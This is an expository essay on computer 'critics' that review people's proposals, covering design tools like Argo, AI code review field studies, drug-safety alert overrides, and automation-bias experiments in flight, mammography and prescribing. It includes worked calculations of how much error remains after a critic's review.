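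Robbins describes a study by Sumner, Bonnardel and Kallak, who observed four professional designers using a tool that critiqued their designs for telephone menus, such as those in voice mail. One typical rule was that callers should always be able to exit by pressing the star key. The designers soon began to anticipate the tool's criticisms and design to avoid them. This is an improvement if the rule is sound and they understand it, but a designer who misunderstands it may avoid good options, which Robbins calls "superstitious" avoidance.

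The experienced designers in that study mostly kept their designs when the program criticized them, and explained why they were right. Robbins considers whether the criticism failed or instead helped by prompting experts to state reasons they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Robbins also thought that raising only clear faults would give up much of what critics could do. The study had four participants, too few to settle the matter, but the researchers judged the system better suited to highly experienced designers. This suggests that the share of comments a designer accepts is a poor measure of a critic's value.

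### A to-do list in place of interruptions

Robbins studied software design at the University of California, Irvine, and built a family of design tools called Argo. Research on how designers work had found that they plan in an orderly way but don't follow their plans. They tend to do next whatever takes the least mental effort, and put off tasks for which they lack information. Guindon, Krasner and Curtis observed software developers and found that the developers had trouble keeping track of postponed problems and returning to them.

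Argo's critics run in the background and put their comments on a list, which the designer can read at any time. In Argo/UML, a tool for drawing diagrams of object-oriented programs, adding a class (a type of object) immediately triggers several criticisms because the class has no name, variables or methods yet. These criticisms are true but not yet useful, and the program withdraws them as the designer fills in the details.

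Robbins wanted critics to be "pessimistic", meaning that they should report possible problems without proving that they are real. Proof is often impossible when the design is unfinished. Pessimistic critics will raise some false alarms, but these are tolerable because the reports go into a list, so the designer doesn't have to deal with each one as it arises. Such a list would be a bad choice in trauma care, where an urgent comment might sit unread.

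In Robbins's main example, a software architect is using another of the tools, Argo/C2, to design a program for editing web pages, and has chosen a spelling component called SpellQuick. One critic compares the messages that SpellQuick exchanges with the rest of the program against those of other components in the library. It finds two, FlexiSpell and FreeSpell, whose messages have the same names and the same number and types of arguments, and adds an item to the list suggesting that she consider them. The critic has no information about what the messages mean or which component works best, so the architect has to judge that herself.

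She can deal with the item in several ways:

- She replaces SpellQuick by hand, or presses "Fix It" and lets a series of dialog boxes guide her through the change.
- She keeps SpellQuick and presses "Dismiss". Argo asks for her reason, stores it, and doesn't show the item again.
- She marks choices of component as a kind of decision that isn't relevant now, and all comments of that kind disappear.
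- She presses "Hush", which turns off this one critic for several minutes.
- She ignores the item and later replaces SpellQuick for reasons of her own, at which point the program withdraws the criticism.

Robbins had built support for guided repairs only in Argo/UML, so the example is partly a plan for the future. He also noticed that if the architect takes the first option and installs FlexiSpell, the critic will probably object again because she hasn't considered FreeSpell, which is irritating.

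### Comparing critics by phase

Robbins compared 13 critiquing systems using a five-phase model called ADAIR, after the initials of the phases. The table applies the model to the kitchen programs and to Argo.

| Phase | What it involves | Kitchen programs | Argo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Selecting the critics that matter now | Requirements form and perspectives | Types of decision that the designer has marked as relevant |
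| Detect | Finding a possible problem | Rules about the floor plan | Rules about the software diagram |
| Advise | Telling the designer | Message with a link to arguments | Item on the to-do list, with an expert to contact |
| Improve | Helping to fix the problem | Examples of other kitchens, but no automatic repair | Instructions and, for some problems, "Fix It" |
| Record | Keeping the outcome for later | Designers can add to the recorded arguments | History of changes and reasons for dismissals |

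Most of the 13 systems left it largely to the user to activate the critics, improve the design and record what was done about each criticism. The lack of a record matters for evaluation as well as for the designer. The ATTENDING programs, for example, had no step for physicians to enter a revised plan, so they provided no evidence of whether anyone had followed their criticism.

Robbins scored each system by counting features. He did not score detection, because he chose not to judge the systems' knowledge and assumed most of it was correct. A critic with wrong rules could therefore score well if it presented them well. Robbins also drew up the scale himself after building a system designed to support all five phases. The comparison is a useful checklist for designers of critics, but it doesn't show which systems improve people's work.

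Robbins considered AIDA's blood-bank experiment the most thorough evaluation of any of the 13, and the only one with overwhelmingly positive results. He reports that technologists without the critic made 29 errors on the four cases, while those with it made three. All three were on the case that AIDA's knowledge didn't cover, where the unaided group made eight. Each group had 16 people, so the 31% reduction usually given for that case must be in percentage points.

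In 1998, Robbins concluded that the systems he reviewed had seen little practical use and that nobody had yet deployed an industrial-strength one. He blamed this partly on a lack of reusable software and authoring tools, which meant each group had to build most of its critic from scratch.

### AI review of code that people wrote

Robbins excluded two programming tools from his definition of a critic. A compiler, which translates a program into a form that a computer can run, rejects code that is illegal in the programming language but accepts bad code that is legal. A program checker such as lint also reports legal code that is probably wrong, but programmers had to run it separately from their editor. Robbins suggested that lint could become the basis of a critic if someone built it into the editor and organized its comments better. Many editors now do something like this, underlining suspicious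 code as the programmer types.

AI review usually comes later, when a programmer submits a finished change for the team to accept, in what is called a "pull request". The reviewer, a language model, typically receives the added and deleted lines and the programmer's description of the change. Some tools also supply related files, the original bug report or the team's coding rules. The model returns comments attached to particular lines, often with replacement code. The programmer can act on each comment, answer it or ignore it, and a colleague usually reviews the change as well.

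Suppose a shop wants to discount orders of ten or more items, but the programmer writes a condition that applies the discount only when the quantity is greater than ten. The code is valid and looks normal, so a compiler or an ordinary checker won't flag it. If the programmer's description includes "ten or more", a language model can compare it with the code and point out that a customer who orders exactly ten items gets no discount. Without the description, the model could only guess what the shop intended.

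By Robbins's standard, reviewing finished changes is rather late. He thought critics should comment while designers still remember why they made a decision, and he gave lower ratings to systems that reviewed only saved files. But waiting until changes are finished avoids complaints about parts the programmer hasn't written yet.

Field studies give mixed evidence on how useful the comments are. In *Automated Code Review in Practice*, Cihan, Haratian, İçöz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 4,335 pull requests from three projects at a company that had adopted an AI reviewer, 1,568 of which had received automated reviews. Developers marked 73.8% of the automated comments as resolved. However, the average time to close a pull request rose about 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend differed between projects. Most of the developers surveyed thought that code quality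 had improved slightly. The drawbacks included mistaken reviews, unnecessary corrections and irrelevant comments.

Tantithamthavorn, Zou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, evaluated an automated code reviewer used at the software company Atlassian. They found that 38.7% of its comments led to a code change. They reported that pull requests took 30.8% less time and that people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments.

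The acceptance rates of 73.8% and 38.7% measure different things, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, so they don't show that the first reviewer was twice as good. The results on time conflict more directly. A longer review might mean developers were fixing real faults or dealing with poor comments, and a shorter one might mean the AI saved reviewers work or they looked less carefully. The fall in human comments at Atlassian is also ambiguous. It is good news if the AI reviewer had already raised those points, but not if colleagues had started to rely on it for problems it misses.

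*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang, Baltes and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tools, examining more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI reviewers in 178 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The reviewers' effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included code and came from a review someone had requested. People who ask for a review have probably already decided to read it, so the last finding doesn't mean that teams should have AI review code only on request.

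None of these results shows what share of the code's faults the AI reviewers caught. The researchers who tested OpenAI's CriticGPT could count missed bugs because contractors had inserted them, but a working project has no list of its faults. Teams could estimate what an AI reviewer missed by tracing bugs found after release to the changes that introduced them, then checking whether the reviewer had commented on the faulty lines. This would leave out bugs that the reviewer caught early, so teams would also need experienced programmers to judge a sample of its comments.

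The published rates also don't separate code that people wrote from code that an AI model wrote for them, so they are limited evidence about critics of human proposals. The person who wrote the discount rule knows what she intended and can judge the comment in a few seconds. A programmer who submitted the same line from an AI assistant may first have to work out what it does. To measure the difference, a company would have to record who or what wrote each change when the programmer submits it, because that is hard to tell from the code alone.

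## When should a critic speak, and how insistently?

An AI reviewer that waits for a finished pull request doesn't interrupt the programmer while she writes, but she may have spent a week building on a mistake by the time it comments. Designers of any critic face a similar trade-off. They have to choose when the critic comments, whether it waits for a request, and how hard its comments are to ignore. These choices are largely independent. A spelling checker usually comments during the work, without being asked, by underlining a word that the writer can leave alone. A hospital's ordering system may also comment unasked during the work, but refuse to send the order to the pharmacy.

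### Before, during or after the work

Before the work starts there is no proposal to review, so a program can only warn about common mistakes. By the two-input definition it isn't acting as a critic, though researchers have usually treated such warnings as part of a critic. A warning can prevent an error without implying that anyone has made it. But everyone has to read it, including people who would have avoided the mistake, and it can influence what they propose. If it includes sample answers, it comes close to machine-first advice.

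A comment during the work reaches people before they make other decisions that depend on the doubtful one. If a kitchen designer learns that the sink is in a bad place before she has arranged the cabinets, she only has to move the sink. But Irandoust notes that an interruption can disrupt short-term memory, so she may have to reconstruct what she was trying to do. The interruption is worse if it concerns a different level of the work, such as a message about drawer handles while she is deciding where the walls should go. AIDA commented on blood-bank technologists' markings right away, which suits a task made up of small steps.

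A critic that comments after the person has finished can examine the whole proposal. But by then the person may be attached to the solution, and correcting one decision may mean redoing several others. Some work also has no clear end. Silverman, quoted by Irandoust, points out that operators in cockpits and control rooms never announce that they have finished one problem and are moving on to the next, so the critic would have to infer it.

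### Silverman's experiments on warning and correcting

Silverman's group at George Washington University compared warnings meant to prevent a mistake with corrections that followed one. In one series of experiments, 145 people, ranging from intermediate to expert in statistics, worked on problems that seemed to need only common sense but required formal probability. A typical problem of this kind concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Many people conclude that someone who tests positive is probably ill, but the probability is about 2%. A warning would remind them beforehand to consider how rare the disease is, while a correction would explain the mistake after a wrong answer.

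Six teams of graduate students each worked out which errors to expect, built critics to address them, and tested the critics with control and experimental groups. According to Silverman and Wenig, warnings were significantly more effective than corrections at every level of skill, and the expert statisticians needed fewer warnings. Corrections after the task were almost always unsuitable as the only strategy, but they became more useful as the problems got harder, because the warnings no longer held people's attention. Perhaps people can't see how a general warning applies to a difficult problem until they have made a mistake on it.

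Irandoust gives figures from one of Silverman's studies of probability problems. In the control group, 4% of the answers were correct. With corrections alone, 69% were correct after the third critique, and with both corrections and warnings, 100% were. Corrections therefore account for most of the improvement. The group that also received warnings got more help in total, so its advantage may have come from the extra help and not from its timing. A group given only warnings, with the same content as the corrections, would have separated the two effects.

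The problems may also have favored warnings. Common sense failed on every one of them, so a warning against relying on it was always relevant. In ordinary work, most decisions don't contain the error the program warns about. An experimenter could mix in problems where the obvious answer is right and count how often the warning leads people to abandon that answer.

A second series used the psychologist Peter Wason's puzzle, in which people try to discover a rule about numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fits. They usually start with 2-4-6. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, which both fit. But the rule is just that the numbers increase, and the quickest way to discover this is to try a sequence that the suspected rule forbids, such as 1-2-3. Among the seventy people who took part in Silverman's version,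 those who received warnings beforehand and criticism as they worked did far better than those who received corrections only afterward. Silverman and Wenig found no evidence that the later corrections had helped anyone.

This is stronger evidence against late criticism than the probability study, where corrections alone raised the score to 69%. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. The puzzle had a time limit, and people who only looked for confirmation used it up on sequences that could not expose their mistake. Someone who gets a probability problem wrong can rework it after a correction.

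One of the group's two critics for real jobs reviewed antenna placement on ships and commented only after the designer had finished. Silverman and Wenig reported that this frustrated competent designers who were missing a particular concept, and concluded that criticism should come before and during the task. But they relied on the reactions of four supervisors and had no version that commented earlier for comparison. The study therefore only weakly supports Silverman and Mezher's judgment that comments at the end too often frustrate users.

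The other critic helped Army staff write the papers that set out what new equipment must be able to do. It had about 1,500 rules, and Silverman and Wenig tested it with 27 experts and 93 students. Staff tended to concentrate on technical details and neglect how the equipment would work in the field, so the program offered model criteria before they wrote anything and corrected their work afterward.

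In Silverman and Wenig's example, an author is writing measures for a satellite communications terminal. The author adopts "receptions successfully completed" from the program's list and writes another measure about successful transmissions on a "dirty battlefield". The program then objects that both are too specific and suggests "communications successfully completed". The author accepts the broader wording but restores the battlefield conditions.

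The correction works well here, and the author improves on it. But the program had earlier suggested one of the two measures it rejected. Silverman and Wenig intended the detailed suggestions to stimulate thought, and did not want authors to put them all in the paper. That is hard to expect of an author on a deadline who is shown a list of phrases that look approved. So early help can create errors that a later critic has to remove.

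### Waiting for a request

A passive critic waits for a request, so it never interrupts, and its user is ready to read what it produces. Irandoust adds that it needs less computing, because it doesn't have to check every action. Its main weakness, as with DxCON, is that people who don't suspect a mistake won't ask for a review.

An active critic can catch such mistakes, but its developers must decide which ones justify an interruption. JANUS, the kitchen-design program, commented unasked and also had a command for requesting a full critique. Offering both lets developers reserve interruptions for serious problems and leave smaller ones for the full critique. This only helps if people ask for the critique, and the designers who used passive critics often asked too late.

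### What physicians do with drug warnings

Drug-order warnings provide the most field experience with critics that comment unasked. When a physician enters an order, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. It may display information beside the order, open a message that the physician has to dismiss, or block the order. Because the software usually records the response, researchers can count how often physicians reject the criticism.

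In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that physicians had overridden between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. A physician who overrides an alert may have read it carefully and found it wrong, although writers often cite such rates as evidence of alert fatigue.

Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined about two million orders, which had triggered 157,483 alerts. Physicians and other prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed patients' charts for a sample of the overrides and judged 53% of that sample to be appropriate.

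The average combines very different kinds of warning. Prescribers overrode 77.4% of the allergy alerts and 78% of the alerts about kidney function, but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Many allergy alerts probably came from old or doubtful entries in the record, or concerned drugs the patient had since taken safely. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two kinds of alert alike, when it should remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why prescribers were ignoring the kidney alerts.

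An inappropriate override doesn't necessarily harm the patient, and reviewers who see only the chart may miss a good reason the prescriber never wrote down. But the 12% figure is low enough that missing reasons seem unlikely to explain most of it. Other possible causes are fatigue, not understanding the recommendation, and the inconvenience of recalculating the dose.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

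In the earlier example of 1,000 treatment plans, 5% were flawed and about a third of the critic's warnings were right. The share of correct warnings falls as errors become rarer. Suppose that only 2% of drug orders are wrong, and that an equally accurate critic catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the sound orders. Of 1,000 orders, 20 are wrong and 980 are sound. The critic flags 18 of the wrong orders and 98 of the sound ones, so 18 of its 116 warnings, or about 16%, are right.

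A physician who judged every one of these warnings correctly would override 98 of them, or 84%. This is well inside the range van der Sijs and colleagues found, so a high override rate can result from sensible users responding to poor warnings.

Catching more errors barely raises the share of warnings that are right above 16%. A critic that caught all 20 wrong orders would issue 118 warnings, of which 17% would be right. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. If the critic flagged only 2% of the sound orders, it would issue about 38 warnings, and nearly half would be right.

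Fewer warnings can also prevent more errors, depending on how users respond. Suppose that physicians heed one in five of the original critic's correct warnings, because most of its warnings waste their time. It then prevents between three and four of the 20 errors. A more selective critic catches 60% of the wrong orders but flags only 1% of the sound ones, so 12 of its about 22 warnings are right. If physicians heed four in five of the correct ones, it prevents between nine and ten errors. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own. The selective critic also misses eight of the 20 errors, which would matter more if physicians had come to depend on it.

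### When the warning blocks the order

One solution to physicians dismissing alerts is to make the alerts hard to dismiss. Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomized trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to an alert that almost completely blocked the second drug or to the usual practice.

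In the group with the block, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients in the group with the block had delays in treatment they needed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the block did more good than harm. If clinicians with the block had behaved like the control group, they would have refrained in about 26 of the 194 cases, so the block presumably stopped about 85 further orders, or roughly 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Most patients who take the two drugs together won't have a serious bleed, especially if someone monitors their blood. But researchers can't identify the patients who would have bled without the alert, whereas they can see delayed treatments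 in the record. Stopping the trial was reasonable, since it had revealed a danger to particular patients, but as a result we can't settle the balance of benefits and harms from this trial.

The block failed when the person knew something the program didn't, which is where critics are supposed to have an advantage. A physician who has decided that a patient's infection justifies the risk can dismiss a message in a few seconds, but a block stops her order, based on the program's incomplete knowledge, until she finds a way around it. Blocks therefore make most sense for orders that are almost never right, such as a tenfold overdose, and even then physicians need a fast way to override them.

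Hospitals can also make warnings more insistent when the danger is greater. Paterno, Maviglia, Gorman and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals whose software used the same knowledge of drug interactions. One tiered its alerts by severity, so the most severe stopped the order and the mildest did not interrupt the prescriber. The other displayed all its alerts the same way. Prescribers accepted 29% of the alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

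Prescribers accepted 100% of alerts about the most severe drug interactions at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital that did not. The 100% is weak evidence that sorting helps, because prescribers could not proceed without removing one of the drugs. Prescribers at the same hospital also accepted more of the moderately severe alerts, which they were free to override, and this is better evidence. But the researchers did not assign the alert designs at random, so differences between the two hospitals' staff or patients may explain some of the gap.

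### When should an AI assistant interrupt?

Language models have brought back the question of timing, because an assistant can now comment on almost anything a person writes. Recent experiments have mostly studied programmers, whose editors record their work moment by moment.

Pu, Lazaro, Arawjo and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers use three versions of an AI assistant. The first responded only to requests, the second also offered help unasked, and the third did both while showing where the AI was working and on what. Offering help unasked made the programmers more efficient than the first version did, but it also disrupted their work. The third version's extra information reduced the disruption. This assistant could write code as well as comment on it, so the gain in efficiency may not carry over to a critic. The disruption probably does, since a programmer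 has to stop and read in either case.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a critic. Fifteen professional programmers spent five days of ordinary work with an assistant that offered suggestions about the quality of their code. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had committed a change (recorded a finished piece of work in the project's history). They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, for example after they had declined an edit.

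This finding supports the idea that a critic should wait for a natural break, but it is not conclusive, because the moments differed in more than timing. Someone who has just rejected an AI's edit may not want another suggestion, even if she isn't in the middle of something. The study also covered only 229 suggestions, and people can engage with a suggestion without fixing a fault.

The programmers also took less time to interpret well-timed suggestions they hadn't requested than answers they had asked for, averaging 45.4 seconds against 101.4. Kuo and colleagues took this as a sign that the suggestions matched what the programmers were thinking about. But people tend to ask for help with harder problems, and the answers to those take longer to read.

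A stronger experiment would keep the critic's comment the same and vary only its timing. Researchers could plant the same fault in each programmer's code and randomly choose whether the critic points it out immediately, at the next commit, or when the programmer submits the finished change. They could then measure how many programmers fix the fault, how much other code they have to rewrite, and how long they take to get back to what they were doing. Omitting the last measure would make an early critic look better, because the time lost to interruptions would not be counted.

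Another approach is to make the interruption less disruptive. *FeedQUAC* (Long, Wannamaker and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion for designers that reads short AI-generated comments aloud in the voices of different personas. Designers reach it through shortcut keys, and it takes up little of the screen. Spoken comments let designers keep their eyes on the drawing, but they can't skim speech like a list, and a voice may distract someone who is thinking in words. Sound therefore seems better suited to quick reactions than to detailed criticism.

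### Advice that rests on designers' judgment

Controlled experiments support warning people before and during a task as well as correcting them afterward, at least for the reasoning errors that Silverman studied. The Philadelphia trial shows that a near-block changes prescribing more than usual practice does but can delay necessary treatment. Field comparisons, which are weaker evidence, support sorting warnings by severity and waiting for a natural break. Much of the remaining advice comes from people who built critics and watched others use them.

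The developers of FRAMER, the critic for laying out program windows, concluded that a critic should interrupt when someone has made a doubtful choice that later choices are likely to depend on. This is sensible, since the longer the critic waits, the more choices may have to be redone. For example, a critic should comment immediately on a doubtful choice of database, while it can wait until the end to mention a badly named button. But the critic's designer has to predict which choices later ones will depend on, and nobody seems to have tested whether a critic that follows this rule does better than one that comments on everything immediately.

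*Embedding Computer-Based Critics* argues that critics built into a design tool can be more focused and less intrusive, because they can filter their comments by what the designer has asked for, as HYDRA did. The argument is persuasive, since a comment that doesn't apply interrupts the designer for no benefit. It would be easy to test by giving two groups the same kitchen rules, switching off the requirements form for one, and counting the irrelevant and useful comments each group receives.

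A critic can praise a plan as well as find fault with it. Irandoust describes a proposal by Vahidov and Elrod for investment software with two critics, an "angel" that defends the user's portfolio and a "devil" that attacks it. The angel might praise a portfolio with a high expected return for meeting the investor's goals, while the devil warns that he can't afford the risk. Vahidov and Elrod expected that more criticism would lead people to look for more alternatives, and that more praise would help them settle on one. Praise can also help people keep the good parts of a proposal when they revise it. But it gives them more to read, and praising a portfolio that is too risky could do more harm than saying nothing.

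Experienced users may want to control the critic. In the study of four designers working on telephone menus, the most skilled were disturbed when the critic repeated a criticism after they had explained why they were breaking the rule. They expected it not to raise the point again for that design. Argo's to-do list, which keeps a dismissed item from coming back, does roughly what they wanted. But the reason for breaking a rule may stop applying. If a designer leaves out an exit key because the menu has only two options, and a colleague later adds six more, the critic should raise the issue again. It can do this only if the designer recorded that the exception depended on the menu being short.

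## What goes wrong when the critic stays silent?

A critic lets most proposals pass without comment, and the person has to decide what that means. Suppose a physician orders a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, and no warning appears. The screen looks the same whatever the reason. The critic may have compared the dose with the patient's latest kidney test and found nothing wrong. It may have a rule about kidney function but no test result to apply it to, or its builders may never have written a rule for this drug. In a hospital that suppresses minor warnings to reduce alert fatigue, the critic may also have found a fault and not displayed it.

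If a physician takes the machine's silence as approval, she may make an error of omission. To measure how often this happens, experimenters need to compare people working with and without the machine on cases where it should have commented but didn't.

### Six events that the aid missed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people working with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Each had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others.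 The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' catch rate as 65%, which doesn't match the average. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

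But the aided students did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, but about two fewer on the events it missed and about four fewer on those where it gave bad advice. If people kept responding in the same way, the aid would stop improving overall scores once it failed on about one event in five.

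On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more events. A warning that the aid is unreliable may therefore change people's beliefs about it without changing how often they look at the gauges.

The monitoring aid is an alarm, not a critic, and the students also had a tracking task that needed constant attention. Both facts limit how far the result applies to a physician who has just written an order.

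### Cancers without a mark

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms is somewhat closer to a critic, because the reader is supposed to examine the films before looking at the marks. In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, such software made no significant difference to the readers' average performance. But according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis of the trial found both positive and negative effects, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

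Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied cancers that the software missed. They gave 20 readers from the trial 60 new cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many that the software had handled badly. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To find out whether the cases were just hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers, who worked without the software and recalled 68%.

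| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% and 54%.

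The software probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. The readers without the software also recalled more of the correctly marked cancers, where the marks were unlikely to do harm, and more of the healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that this group was somewhat more inclined to recall women in general. If so, a fair estimate of the harm from silence would be smaller than 25 percentage points, though probably not zero.

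The readers had good reason to find an unmarked case reassuring. The software put an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false alarms, so a case with no marks stood out. In each of the trial's earlier sets of 60, it had left one or two cancers and six to eleven normal cases unmarked. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody had told the readers about the change, and they didn't seem to notice it. Five of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterward said the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

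Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways silence could have misled the readers. Some may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly and never seen the cancer. Others may have seen something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The second mistake could also happen with a critic of treatment plans. A physician who is uneasy about a dose may stop worrying when no warning appears, even if the critic has no rule about that drug.

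### When a drug alert fails to fire

Drug alerts are true critics. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when these alerts fail. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to enter prescriptions for nine fictional patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. For three patients the alert system worked, for three it failed, and for three the researchers told the students that it was off. The students could look up any drug in a built-in reference.

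With the alerts off, students missed the dangerous drug 49.1% of the time. With the alerts on, they missed it 8.3% of the time when the right alert appeared and 77.8% of the time when it failed to appear. Neither interruptions nor longer drug lists significantly affected the errors that faulty alerts caused.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examined how often the same students had checked the reference. The students opened the page on the dangerous drug 47% of the time with the alerts off, but only 15% when the alerts were on and failed to flag it. Failing to look explains much of the harm, but 46% of those who opened the page still missed the error. In another analysis, students who missed errors had a lighter mental load than those who caught them, so they were not simply overloaded.

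The 77.8% is hard to interpret because whenever the system failed to warn about the dangerous drug, it also gave a false alarm about a safe one. A student who had just dealt with the false alarm may have thought she had found the problem with that list. So the figure measures the combined effect of the missing warning and the false one. An experiment with a third kind of failure, in which no alert appeared at all, would separate the two.

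Critics often comment on one part of a proposal and miss a fault in another. Something similar may happen when language models review code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and helped them find more minor problems, but not more serious ones, and saved no time. The study does not show that the reviews caused developers to miss serious problems. To test that, researchers could plant a serious bug in each program and compare how often developers find it with no review and with a review that lists only minor problems.

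The blood-bank results seem to conflict with those on prescribing, because technologists made fewer errors with AIDA even on the case it handled poorly. AIDA's correct comments on that case may be enough to explain the improvement. But the technologists also had to rule out each antibody themselves before the critic could comment, whereas the medical students copied drugs from a list someone else had written. Proposing first may protect people only when they have to examine the case to make the proposal. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by having half the students choose the drugs themselves.

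### How much error remains

Five quantities determine how many errors get past a critic:

- *h* is the share of proposals that are wrong when the person submits them.
- *c* is the share of those wrong proposals that the critic flags.
- *a* is the share of those correct flags that lead to a correction.
- *f* is the share of sound proposals that the critic flags.
- *b* is the share of those false alarms that lead the person to spoil a sound proposal.

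The critic removes a fraction *ca* of the wrong proposals, so *h*(1 − *ca*) of all proposals remain wrong. It also spoils (1 − *h*)*fb* of them. The error that remains is therefore

E = h(1 − ca) + (1 − h)fb

Suppose that 10% of a physician's plans are wrong, that the critic flags 80% of those, and that she corrects three-quarters of the ones it flags. The critic also flags 5% of her sound plans, and she changes one in ten of those to a wrong plan. Her final error rate, E, is then 4.45%, so the critic cuts her errors by more than half.

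Now suppose that she checks her plans less carefully because she expects the critic to catch her mistakes, and that 20% of the plans she submits are wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 plans.

| Per 1,000 plans | No critic | Critic, same care | Critic, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when submitted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong and never flagged | – | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged but not corrected | – | 20 | 40 |
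| Sound but spoiled by a false alarm | – | 4.5 | 4 |
| Errors that remain | 100 | 44.5 | 84 |

The remaining error is now 8.4%, and most of the benefit is gone. The benefit disappears when *h* reaches about 24%, and beyond that the physician would make fewer errors without the critic.

*h* increases before the critic has said anything, so having the person propose first doesn't prevent the increase. The physician may write her plan carelessly because she knows a review will follow.

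The formula also gives the chance that a plan is wrong when the critic stays silent. In the second column, the critic doesn't comment on 875 plans, and 20 of them are wrong. Silence reduces the chance that a plan is wrong from 10% to about 2.3%, so the physician is right to find it somewhat reassuring. If the physician plans with less care, 40 of the 800 plans without a comment are wrong, or 5%. But these are averages over every kind of mistake. If the critic has no rules about kidney function, its silence doesn't change the chance that a dose is wrong for the patient's kidneys.

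It therefore matters which mistakes people stop looking for. If the extra 100 wrong plans in the last column contain only faults the critic always flags, 25 of them remain and the total is 69 errors, or 6.9%. If they contain only faults it can't detect, all 100 remain and the total is 144, compared with the 100 errors the physician would make alone. The formula misses this difference because it uses one value of *c* for every kind of mistake, so it should be calculated separately for each kind where possible.

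The prescribing experiment gives rough real values. Students let through 49.1% of the dangerous drugs when they had no alert system and 77.8% when the system failed to alert them, so *h* rose by more than half. Correct alerts cut the figure to 8.3%, which implies that *a* was about 0.89. On these figures, and ignoring false alarms, alerts would reduce missed errors overall only if they fired for at least 41% of the dangerous drugs. Most working alert systems probably exceed that rate on the faults they cover, but they may fall far below it on faults their builders left out.

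False alarms were more harmful in the experiment than in the example. Students left out a safe drug 64.3% of the time when an alert wrongly warned about it, compared with 7.4% when the alerts were off. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.6 in the original example would make E 6.7%, and the benefit would disappear when *h* reached about 19%. Experienced physicians override most alerts, so both their *a* and their *b* are probably lower.

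A more accurate critic can still help when people are more careless. If it caught 95% of wrong plans, the benefit in the original example would last until *h* reached about 34%. But people tend to check less when a machine rarely fails. Lyell and colleagues warn that users of highly accurate systems are even less able to detect the remaining failures, so a hospital can't assume *h* will stay the same when it improves the critic.

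### A second person, training and reminders

Skitka tested several ways to get people to keep checking, with 144 students who did the flight task alone or in pairs. Some were told that they must verify the aid's recommendations, and others learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

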